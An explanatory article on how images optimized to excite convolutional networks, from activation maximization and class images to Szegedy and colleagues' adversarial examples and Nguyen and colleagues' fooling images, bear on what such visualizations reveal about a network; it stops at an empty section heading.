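# Adversarial examples, fooling images and what visualizations of convolutional networks show

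## Images made to excite a network and what they were taken to show, 2009 to 2013

Feature visualization is a way of studying an artificial neural network by making images that excite it. A researcher picks one of the numbers the network computes, and a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to increase that number. The researcher then looks at the finished image for clues to what the number represents. Nearly the same computation produces adversarial examples, which are images with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network misclassify them. It can also produce patterns that mean nothing to a person but that a network labels with near certainty. If a search that produces a recognizable dog can also produce static that the network labels "dog", the recognizable dog may be weaker evidence about the network than it seems.

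The idea of looking for an image that excites a network comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) present the search in artificial networks as the same experiment, except that a program can build the stimulus from scratch.

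### What a convolutional classifier computes

Most of the early work concerned convolutional networks that classify images. The standard example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A variant of it won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The contest uses about 1.2 million of these photographs for training, in 1000 classes.

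An image enters AlexNet as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The program subtracts the training set's average from these values, so zero means average rather than black. The numbers then pass through eight layers with adjustable weights. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the image, each a grid of weights 11 pixels on a side. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The result is large where the patch resembles the filter. The network then sets negative results to zero. After some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest result in each small neighbourhood. The next four layers are also convolutional and filter the previous layer's output in the same way. In the last three layers, every number depends on all the numbers in the preceding layer.

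A unit is either one of these computed numbers or one channel of a convolutional layer, which contains the results of a single filter at all positions. A unit's value for a given image is its activation. AlexNet has about 650,000 individual units and 60 million weights.

The final layer has 1000 units, one for each class, and their activations are the class scores, also called logits. A class score has no natural scale. To get probabilities, the network passes all the scores through the softmax function, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives in this form (S_c is the score of class c):

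P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

The result P_c is the network's confidence in class c, and it depends on every score. If three classes have scores 5, 3 and 1, the first gets a confidence of about 87%. Lowering the other two scores to zero raises its confidence to about 99%, although its own score has not changed. Adding 100 to all three scores leaves every confidence the same.

Training adjusts the weights to raise the logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, averaged over the training photographs. It therefore rewards a lead of the correct label's score over the other scores on those photographs. It does not directly constrain how high any score should be, or how the network should score images unlike those in the training set.

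Once the weights are fixed after training, a class score is a function of the image's 150,528 pixel values. Its gradient gives, for each value, the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, can compute all 150,528 rates in one backward pass through the layers. Moving all the pixels a small step along the gradient raises the score, and a researcher can repeat the process to raise it further.

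### Activation maximization, 2009

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned this into a method for interpreting units and named it activation maximization. Researchers could already inspect a first layer, because the weights of a first-layer filter form a little picture of their own, typically an edge or a pen stroke. Units further up have no such picture. One could search a dataset for the images that activate a unit most, but Erhan and colleagues saw difficulties there: how many images to keep, how to find what they have in common, and which part of each image matters. (If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, as the 2019 survey puts it, does it respond to the bird or to the branch?) They proposed to search among all possible inputs instead:

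find the x that maximizes h_ij(θ, x), subject to ||x|| = ρ

Here h_ij is the activation of unit i in layer j, θ stands for the fixed weights, and ||x|| is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum w·x plus a constant, so without a limit on the norm, increasing the contrast could raise its activation indefinitely. With the limit, the input that maximizes the activation is ρw/||w||, which is the filter itself, scaled to norm ρ. The method therefore gives the correct answer for first-layer units, the one case where researchers already knew it.

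For higher units there is no such formula, and the search goes like this:

1. Fill an image with random values, each pixel drawn independently between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the pixels a step along the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation barely rises any more.

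Erhan and colleagues ran this optimization from nine random starts per unit and kept the image with the highest activation. They used a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder, each with three layers and no convolution. Both networks were small by later standards and learned without labels, from 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural scenes.

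They were surprised that most starting points led to roughly the same picture and to similar activations. The activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels, so one would expect different starting points to end on different peaks. Some third-layer pictures looked like distorted digits, others like corners. They also fed each unit's picture to the other units and found that the pictures mostly excited the unit they came from.

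They wrote cautiously that the pattern that excites a unit most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". They also reported that on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier only because those images were so simple. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) objected that the search needs a careful starting point and does not show how the image can vary and still excite the unit. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes the method in nearly the same words as the 2009 paper.

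Researchers soon drew bolder conclusions from such images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then looked for a unit that detects faces. They tested every unit on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. The best unit separated faces from other things with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for labelling every image "not a face". To verify that this unit responded most to faces, they looked at the 48 test images that activated it most and at one image optimized to activate it under a fixed norm. They wrote that these results "confirm that the tested neuron indeed learns the concept of faces".

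The word "concept" makes a stronger claim than anything in the 2009 report, but most of the support for it came from real images. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the frames that contained faces, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about as good as a simple filter on the pixels. This suggests that the unit's selectivity came largely from the faces in the training set. The optimized image served as a check on a conclusion that the test set had already suggested.

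### The class images of December 2013

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought activation maximization to ImageNet classifiers. Their network resembled AlexNet and did slightly better: the correct label was missing from its five most probable ones for 17.7% of the validation photographs. Because it had learned from labels, they did not have to hunt for an interesting unit as Le and colleagues had. Each unit in the last layer already belonged to a named class. For a class c they looked for the image I that maximizes

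S_c(I) − λ||I||²

The first term is the class score. The second is a penalty on large pixel values, which replaces the fixed norm of 2009, and λ sets its strength. Each gradient step adds a multiple of ∂S_c/∂I − 2λI to the image. The first part of this expression changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and the second moves every pixel value towards zero.

They started from the zero image. The network was trained on images with the training mean subtracted, so the zero image corresponds to the average training image, in which no object is visible. After the search, they added the mean back so that the result could be displayed.

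The penalty is also a crude assumption about what images look like. Nguyen and colleagues' survey treats it as a Gaussian prior, under which the most likely image is the average one and any departure from it costs the same whatever its shape. Real photographs are smooth in most places and have sharp edges in a few, and the penalty contains nothing of that. (Later researchers built much stronger priors.)

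The resulting pictures show fragments of the class, often several in one image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune mention dog faces, fox ears and cup handles in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Yosinski, Clune and colleagues wanted clearer pictures, and called these pictures "slightly discernible" in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015).

Simonyan and colleagues described their generated images in two ways. When they introduce the method, they call the image "representative of the class in terms of the ConvNet class scoring model", which is close to a restatement of the formula. Later they say it shows "the notion of a class, memorised by a ConvNet". This is a stronger claim, because a notion of a fox should include what makes something a fox and exclude what doesn't, and a high score for one picture doesn't establish either.

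They also did not report the confidence that their images received. An image can score high for "fox" and even higher for another class, so a reader could not tell whether the network would label the fox picture a fox. The 2014 replication by Nguyen and colleagues maximized confidence directly and reached 99.99%. Other methods of the time began from a photograph. For example, Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network projects a unit's activation back onto the pixels that caused it, and the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues mark the pixels that most affect a class score.

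### Why the score and not the confidence

Simonyan and colleagues maximized a class's score rather than its confidence because confidence can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, as in the three-class example above. A picture made by maximizing confidence might show the absence of other classes and little of the class itself. They also tried maximizing confidence, but the results "were not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of their reasoning.

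It may not be. The gradient of the confidence is

∂P_c/∂I = P_c · (∂S_c/∂I − Σ_j P_j ∂S_j/∂I)

The sum inside the brackets pushes down the scores of rival classes, and the factor P_c multiplies the whole expression. If a network starts with its confidence spread evenly over 1000 classes, P_c is 0.001 and the search hardly moves. The 2019 survey suggests that this poor conditioning, and not the effect on rivals, may have spoiled the earlier attempts. Maximizing the logarithm of the confidence removes P_c but keeps the sum, so it should show which of the two was responsible. The survey reports that this works well, but in a system that also had a learned image prior, which could account for the better result by itself. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, tried a similar change and saw no improvement over the raw probabilities, though they too preferred the look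 of pictures made from scores. The two reports therefore leave the cause open.

Maximizing the score also has drawbacks. According to the survey, an image optimized for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit as well because the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what sets a hartebeest apart. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports something similar for maps of the evidence in a photograph. The maps for different dog breeds look almost the same when computed from the scores but differ when computed from the confidences.

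Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax confidences unchanged, even if the amount varies from image to image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering a classifier so that its score gradients change but its confidences don't. Heatmaps computed from the scores then highlight the wrong part of the picture. Likewise, two networks could agree on every confidence for every input and still yield different class images of a fox. Even if ordinary training doesn't produce such extreme cases, the class score is not the same thing as what the network does when it classifies.

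### Three premises

To get from an optimized image to a network's notion of a class, one has to assume three things:

1. A high score means that the network's concept is present in the image.
2. The chosen unit is the right thing to ask about.
3. What appears in the picture comes from the network and not from the search.

Neither the training objective nor the validation error constrains a network's score on an optimized image, which is far from the photographs in the data. In 2013, however, the first premise rested on the network's accuracy. Scores track labels well on photographs, so it was natural to suppose that an image with a very high score contains a great deal of whatever the score tracks.

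The second premise looks safest for class scores, because training attaches a label to each of those units. It had less support for hidden units. Erhan and colleagues had shown that their pictures were mostly specific to a single unit within its layer, but they had not compared single units with weighted combinations of units, which might have given equally tidy pictures.

Olah and colleagues later argued that optimization separates what causes a unit's behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. The agreement between nine random starts in 2009 also counts in favour of optimization, since a pattern that appears from every start can hardly be an accident of one of them. But the starts already disagreed at 20 × 20 pixels, and Simonyan and colleagues described only one start, the zero image, for inputs hundreds of times larger. Some of what their pictures show comes from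 the search. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes images made with this kind of penalty as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places, and the penalty causes the grey.

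## Random directions and imperceptible changes, December 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) published *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* in the same month as Simonyan and colleagues' paper. They reported that a random mixture of a layer's units seems as easy to interpret as a single unit, and that a change too small to see can make a network mislabel a photograph. Two of the seven authors had developed visualization methods, Erhan with activation maximization and Fergus with the deconvolutional network.

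The imperceptible changes started a field of research, and few people now remember the random mixtures. ICLR (2024), a machine-learning conference, named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, and the award citation covers only the imperceptible changes.

### A single unit against a random mixture

A common way to interpret a hidden unit is to look at the real images that activate it most. Let φ(x) be the list of all activations in a layer when the network receives image x. The best image for unit i is then

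x′ = argmax_{x ∈ I} ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

Here I is a set of images that the network did not see in training, and e_i is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The angle brackets mean "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products", so the formula simply picks out the activation of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a list of random weights, v:

x′ = argmax_{x ∈ I} ⟨φ(x), v⟩

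Such a list of weights is a direction in activation space. A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight.

They compared the two on a convolutional network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then on AlexNet with the ImageNet validation photographs. For each unit or direction, they showed a row of the images that activated it most. In AlexNet, some units had rows of white flowers or of round, spiky flowers, and some random directions had rows of white dogs or of dogs with brown heads. The rows looked equally coherent, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations". They interpreted this to mean that the layer's activation space as a whole holds the meaning, rather than its separate units.

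Erhan and colleagues did not make this comparison in their 2009 work. If random combinations of units produce equally coherent sets of pictures, then a coherent set for a single unit is not evidence that the unit is special.

Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye, which is a weakness because people are good at finding a theme in a row of pictures. Their descriptions were also loose enough to fit varied images, such as that of an MNIST unit that supposedly responded to "an upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". They did not count how many units or directions had no theme. Coherent rows also have a mundane explanation. If a layer gives similar images similar activations, the top images along almost any direction will resemble each other, whether or not the network uses that direction.

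### Counting concepts in a rotated layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's impression with a count. They assembled a dataset in which the images carry labels for 1197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then tested each unit as follows:

1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset.
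2. Mark the regions of each image where the activation exceeds it.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled, over the whole dataset.

A unit with a ratio above 0.04 counts as a detector for that concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. They then rotated the layer, replacing its units with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. A rotation loses no information, because a later computation can reverse it exactly. The count fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as units. Smaller rotations lowered it less.

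In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two more networks, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the count fell in both. They also found combinations of units that would have passed the 2013 test. The top images for one combination looked highly consistent and suggested that it detected heads. But top images are weak evidence about the rest of a dataset, and over the whole dataset this combination matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

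The count misses units that detect something outside the 1197 concepts, and its threshold of 0.04 is lenient. When Bau and colleagues asked people to check labels for interpretable units in the fifth layer, the checkers accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. But such errors seem unlikely to explain the 80% drop, since the count used the same concepts and threshold before and after the rotation.

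Olah and colleagues reported a similar impression in *Feature Visualization* after looking at real and optimized images. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than units did. They hand-picked the random directions they displayed. Their impression fits both earlier results. One can find coherent random directions, as Szegedy and colleagues claimed, but such directions are not as good as units.

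### Why units are special, and how special

One explanation is that most layers apply a non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero, to each unit separately. This treats the unit directions differently from all others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such a set of directions a privileged basis, and notes that it makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

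Two retraining experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on how much the unit directions matter, probably because one rotated the values after the non-linear step and the other before it. Zhou and colleagues rotated the output of AlexNet's last pooling step, after the non-linear step, and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy reached 51.7%, against 51.9% when they retrained without a rotation. The next layer begins with a weighted sum, so it could undo the rotation. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated layers of a small image classifier before the non-linear step and found that retraining could not repair the damage. The network set negative values to zero along the wrong directions and lost information that no later layer could recover.

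In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested the cause more directly by training small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) with non-linear functions designed to privilege directions other than those of the units. After training, the activations clustered around the new directions instead of the unit directions. So, at least in networks of this size, the unit directions matter because of the function that acts on them.

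Separately trained networks don't necessarily end up with the same units. Brown and colleagues matched the units of such networks as well as they could, and in all but the narrowest networks the match was worse than between two untrained ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the unit directions of different networks align better than chance. The two measures differ, and both results are compatible with units that are partly shared but far from identical.

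Directions found by clustering are a stronger comparison for units than random directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped the activations in an early layer of an image classifier into clusters and used the cluster centres as directions. They scored each direction by how similar its top five images were, using a second network whose ratings agreed moderately well with people's. The cluster directions scored higher than the units. This was also true in untrained networks, so part of the advantage may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

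The case for studying individual units is therefore weaker, but it still holds in part. Hidden units are a better choice than random directions, but other directions may be better still. One possible reason is superposition, which later research took up. Class scores remain the safer choice. They are also directions, since AlexNet computes each one as a weighted sum of the 4096 units in the layer below, plus a constant, but training chose the weights for a named class.

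### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

For the second result, Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l:

minimize ||r||, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f is the network's answer and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition, called a box constraint, keeps every value between 0 and 1 so the result is still a valid image.

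Nobody knows an efficient way to solve this problem exactly for a deep network. The answer f jumps from one label to another, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a loss, a smooth quantity that falls as the network moves towards answering l:

minimize c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The constant c sets the price of changing the image. If c is very large, the best choice is to change nothing and the label stays right. If it is very small, the search changes the image more than necessary. The useful value is the largest c that still produces label l. (The 2013 text asks for the minimum c, which would be correct if the constant multiplied the loss.)

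Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, wrote out a version of the procedure in full. Their constant C does multiply the loss, so they look for the smallest value that works:

1. Start with a tiny C and double it until the search produces the chosen label.
2. Try the value halfway between the largest C known to fail (zero at first) and the smallest known to succeed.
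3. Replace one end of the interval, depending on whether the search succeeded.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the interval is negligible, and keep the last successful change.

Each trial is a run of L-BFGS, an optimization method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient ascent or descent. The box-constrained version also keeps the pixels within their range. The procedure would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex, with a single valley. Because a deep network's loss has many valleys, the true smallest change may be smaller than the one the search finds.

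In the best-known examples, Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs of a school bus, a dog and other subjects so that AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich", though each looks the same as the original to a person. Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. Over 64 randomly chosen examples, the average was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. They found close adversarial examples for every image they tried, on the MNIST networks, on AlexNet and on a car classifier built on top of Le and colleagues' network.

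Whether a change fools the networks depends far more on its direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adding random Gaussian noise to the digits. Accuracy was still 51% when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The changes found by the search reduced accuracy to 0% at a size of about 0.06.

### What the ostriches imply about high scores

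The search for an image classified as an ostrich is closely related to the search for a class image. Both penalize distance from the starting image, which was the average training image for Simonyan and colleagues and a photograph for Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy and colleagues also lowered a loss instead of raising a class score. The two searches otherwise work alike, but the class image search gives fragments of dog faces, while the ostrich search gives a bus that looks unchanged.

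This weakens the premise that a high score means the network's concept is present in the image. That premise rested on the network's accuracy on photographs, and the altered images are almost identical to photographs. If scores can stop matching visible content after such small changes, accuracy on photographs is weak evidence that scores match the content of optimized images, which differ from photographs much more.

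The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, for two reasons. First, Szegedy and colleagues did not report whether the altered images scored as high for "ostrich" as images of real ostriches do, or only high enough to beat the other classes. Second, although the visible fragments in Simonyan and colleagues' pictures presumably raise the class score, since the search put them there, a viewer cannot tell how much of the score comes from them and how much from faint patterns spread across the same image.

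### Errors shared between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested several small networks on MNIST and found that many of the changes made against one network also caused errors in others. This would not be expected if the changes exploited accidents of one network's training. Changes of average size 0.1 made against a simple linear classifier caused error rates of 35.9% and 27.3% in two networks with hidden layers, while Gaussian noise of the same size caused no errors in either. An autoencoder-based classifier was more resistant, with an error rate of 9.8%.

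These networks had all learned from the same digit images, which could explain shared mistakes. So Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified.

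| Change to the digits | Average size | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made against A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made against B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made against C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made against A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made against B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
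| Made against C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fool A barely transfer to C. They cause an error rate of 5.9% there, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. The search stops as soon as A gives the wrong answer, so the altered digits lie just past A's boundary between two classes, and C still answers correctly if its boundary is slightly further away. When Szegedy and colleagues amplified the same changes to a size of 0.1, C's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. The same directions in pixel space therefore cause errors in both networks, even though the two share no training digits.

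Overfitting to particular training images cannot explain this transfer. The networks share the task, the kind of data and, for A and C, the design. Transfer also makes it harder to dismiss adversarial changes as meaningless, because a pattern that works on independently trained networks must correspond to something they all learned. The 2013 experiments don't show what that is, and the transfer tables cover only small networks and handwritten digits.

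Szegedy and colleagues also tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, an early form of adversarial training. A small MNIST network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained without adversarial examples.

### Layer-by-layer bounds

To see where the instability might come from, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet can enlarge a change in its input. The relevant quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

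||φ(x + r) − φ(x)|| ≤ L·||r||

holds for every input x and every change r. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W can stretch a change by at most the largest singular value of W. Setting negative values to zero cannot stretch it further, and neither can max pooling. Each layer therefore has a bound that one can calculate from its weights, and the product of these bounds is a bound for the whole network.

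For AlexNet, the bounds ranged from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, so the first layer alone could almost triple the size of a change. The product of all eight bounds is about 790,000.

A small bound would prove that the network is stable. If the bound is L and the leading class score is ahead of every other by a margin d, no change shorter than d/(√2·L) can alter the answer. A network with a large bound may still be stable, because the true constant can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose a first layer multiplies one number by 10 and another by 0.1, and a second layer multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return their input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Multiplying the bounds amounts to assuming that the change each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer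 stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not imply adversarial examples, and suggested penalizing the bounds during training.

Later measurements show how loose the product can be. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a product of 727, while the largest value observed on actual images was 19.28. The true constant must lie between the two. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is practical for large networks in general. A tighter method in the same paper reduced a bound for AlexNet from 36 million to approximately 5.5 million, which is still too large to guarantee anything useful. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2013 ones, since they depend on the trained weights and on how the steps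 between layers are treated. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), some methods that scale well still give no formal guarantee, though their estimates are often tight.

The evidence that AlexNet is unstable therefore comes from the altered images it classified as ostriches, not from the bounds. The bounds also don't explain why the same change should fool two networks, since they only limit how far a change could grow.

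### Rare but dense "pockets"

Szegedy and colleagues ended by asking why a network that classifies new photographs well should fail on images that look identical to them. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, so rare that a test set almost never contains an image from one, yet so widespread that one lies near nearly every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are dense, meaning that every interval on the number line, however small, contains some.

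Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier that behaves this way. It is meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones, but it answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. A number picked at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier would pass any random test. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, which the classifier gets wrong.

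In an ordinary neural network, the class scores vary continuously with the pixels, so if "ostrich" leads by any margin at one image, it also leads at all images within some small distance. Every adversarial example with a clear lead is therefore part of a region with some volume, and the conjecture cannot be literally true of such a network. It can still hold in a weaker form, that these regions are small or at least hard to hit.

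Those are different claims, and the noise experiments support only the second. Tanay and Griffin point out that a random change in a space with many dimensions is unlikely to head towards a nearby boundary. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so random noise typically moves the image in any one direction by only about 1/28 of the noise's total length (28 is the square root of 784). Even if the region of wrong answers filled half of the space, everything beyond a flat boundary, noise as large as the adversarial change would nearly always miss it.

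Tabacof and Valle tested the size of the regions by adding random noise to images already inside them. They made 125 adversarial images for OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, added noise to each one 100 times at every noise level, and recorded the network's classifications. Moving an image completely out of the wrong class took considerably stronger noise than the change that had put it there, so the regions are not isolated points or slivers. They were less stable than the surroundings of the original photographs, though, and varied a lot from one image to the next.

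Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, later listed the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets as a common myth in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, arguing that networks misclassify most arbitrary points in image space. One network labelled about 70% of random noise samples as horses with high confidence. That is good evidence about images far from any photograph, but it doesn't settle how large the adversarial regions next to photographs are. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* still treats their size as an open question.

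The conjecture also doesn't explain why training should produce such strange decision rules, a question Tanay and Griffin raised. The 2013 paper offers little beyond the suggestion that deep networks are highly non-linear. Within a year, Szegedy had proposed the opposite explanation with Goodfellow and Shlens. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that the networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions.

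## Unrecognizable images classified with near certainty, 2014 to 2015

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so that a network mislabeled them, although a person could still see the bus or dog they showed. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues created images from scratch that show nothing a person would recognize, but that AlexNet labels as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. They called these fooling images. They had originally hoped that searching for images with high confidence would produce recognizable pictures. They used three kinds of search, one adapted from the class-image method of Simonyan and colleagues.

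### One champion per class

The other two searches were evolutionary. An evolutionary algorithm needs no gradients: it makes random changes to candidate solutions, measures the results and keeps the best. Nguyen and colleagues used a variant called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in general form. The user divides the possible solutions into cells, such as robots of each height and weight, and the algorithm looks for the best solution in every cell, such as the fastest robot of that size. For fooling images, each class is a cell, and the best image is the one with the highest confidence in that class:

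1. Generate random images and compute the network's confidence in every class for each of them.
2. For each class, store the image with the highest confidence as its champion.
3. Pick a champion at random, copy it and change the copy at random.
4. Run the copy through the network.
5. Wherever the copy beats a class's champion, let it take that champion's place.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5.

A descendant of the best image for one class can therefore become the best image for another. Mouret and Clune call this goal switching, and cite evidence that it finds better solutions than a separate search for each cell. Nguyen and colleagues report that searching for one class at a time did not affect their results, so fooling images do not depend on MAP-Elites.

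### Two ways to store a picture

The effect of a random change depends on how the program stores the picture. The direct encoding is a plain list of pixel values, with 784 grey values for a handwritten digit or 196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image. The numbers start out random. In each mutation, every number has a separate chance of changing, which starts at 10% and halves every 1000 generations (batches of new copies). The pictures look like television static because neighbouring pixels change independently.

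The indirect encoding stores each picture as a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and returns the pixel's colour. The program runs the CPPN once for every pixel to draw the picture. Each node in the CPPN applies a simple function, such as a sine or a Gaussian, to a weighted sum of its inputs. A Gaussian of x has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, so it makes the picture symmetrical. A sine of y rises and falls down the picture, which produces repeated horizontal bands. Mutations change the CPPN's weights and functions and add nodes, so the search begins with simple patterns and moves on to more complex ones. One mutation can alter the whole picture in a coordinated way.

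The CPPN encoding can produce recognizable pictures. On the website Picbreeder, visitors evolve CPPN pictures by choosing the ones they like, and some of the results resemble real objects. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a selection of these through AlexNet, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had given the picture.

### Static and patterns with confident labels

Nguyen and colleagues began with LeNet, a small convolutional network that misclassified 0.94% of the MNIST test digits. With the direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, an image of static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. By generation 200 the median confidence was 99.99%. The CPPN encoding reached the same median with images that had more strokes and regularity but still did not look like digits. Across separate runs, images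 labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

LeNet was trained on only 60,000 small images, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a larger dataset might prevent the problem. The direct encoding was much less effective at fooling AlexNet, which was trained on a larger dataset. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1000 classes was 21.59%, although for 45 classes the encoding produced static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after only 5000 generations. This was close to AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real validation photographs that it classified correctly, and well above its median of 60.3% on all validation photographs.

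The low figure for static is due more to the search than to AlexNet. Under the stated mutation schedule, a copy differs from its parent in about 20,000 numbers at first, but in fewer than one on average after generation 15,000, so the search had almost stopped by then. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both searches at their original length and then with many more images per class. They also tested two newer classifiers: ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

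| Search | AlexNet, 2014 | AlexNet, 2025 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, original length | 21.59% | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct, longer run | – | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| CPPN, original length | 88.11% | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, longer run | – | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |

*Median confidence in the intended class over 1000 ImageNet classes.*

The longer search found static that AlexNet classified with 99.91% confidence, so the larger dataset had only slowed the search. ViT-B/16 was the newest of the three classifiers and the easiest to fool with static.

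In the 2014 experiment, dogs and cats were the hardest classes to produce high-confidence images for. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. ImageNet has many photographs of dogs and cats, so the network may have overfitted less on them. It may also be that ImageNet has many similar breeds, so a pattern that raises the score for "Japanese spaniel" probably raises the score for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and neither gets a high confidence. In that case, the images could still have had high class scores.

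### Visible features and repeated parts

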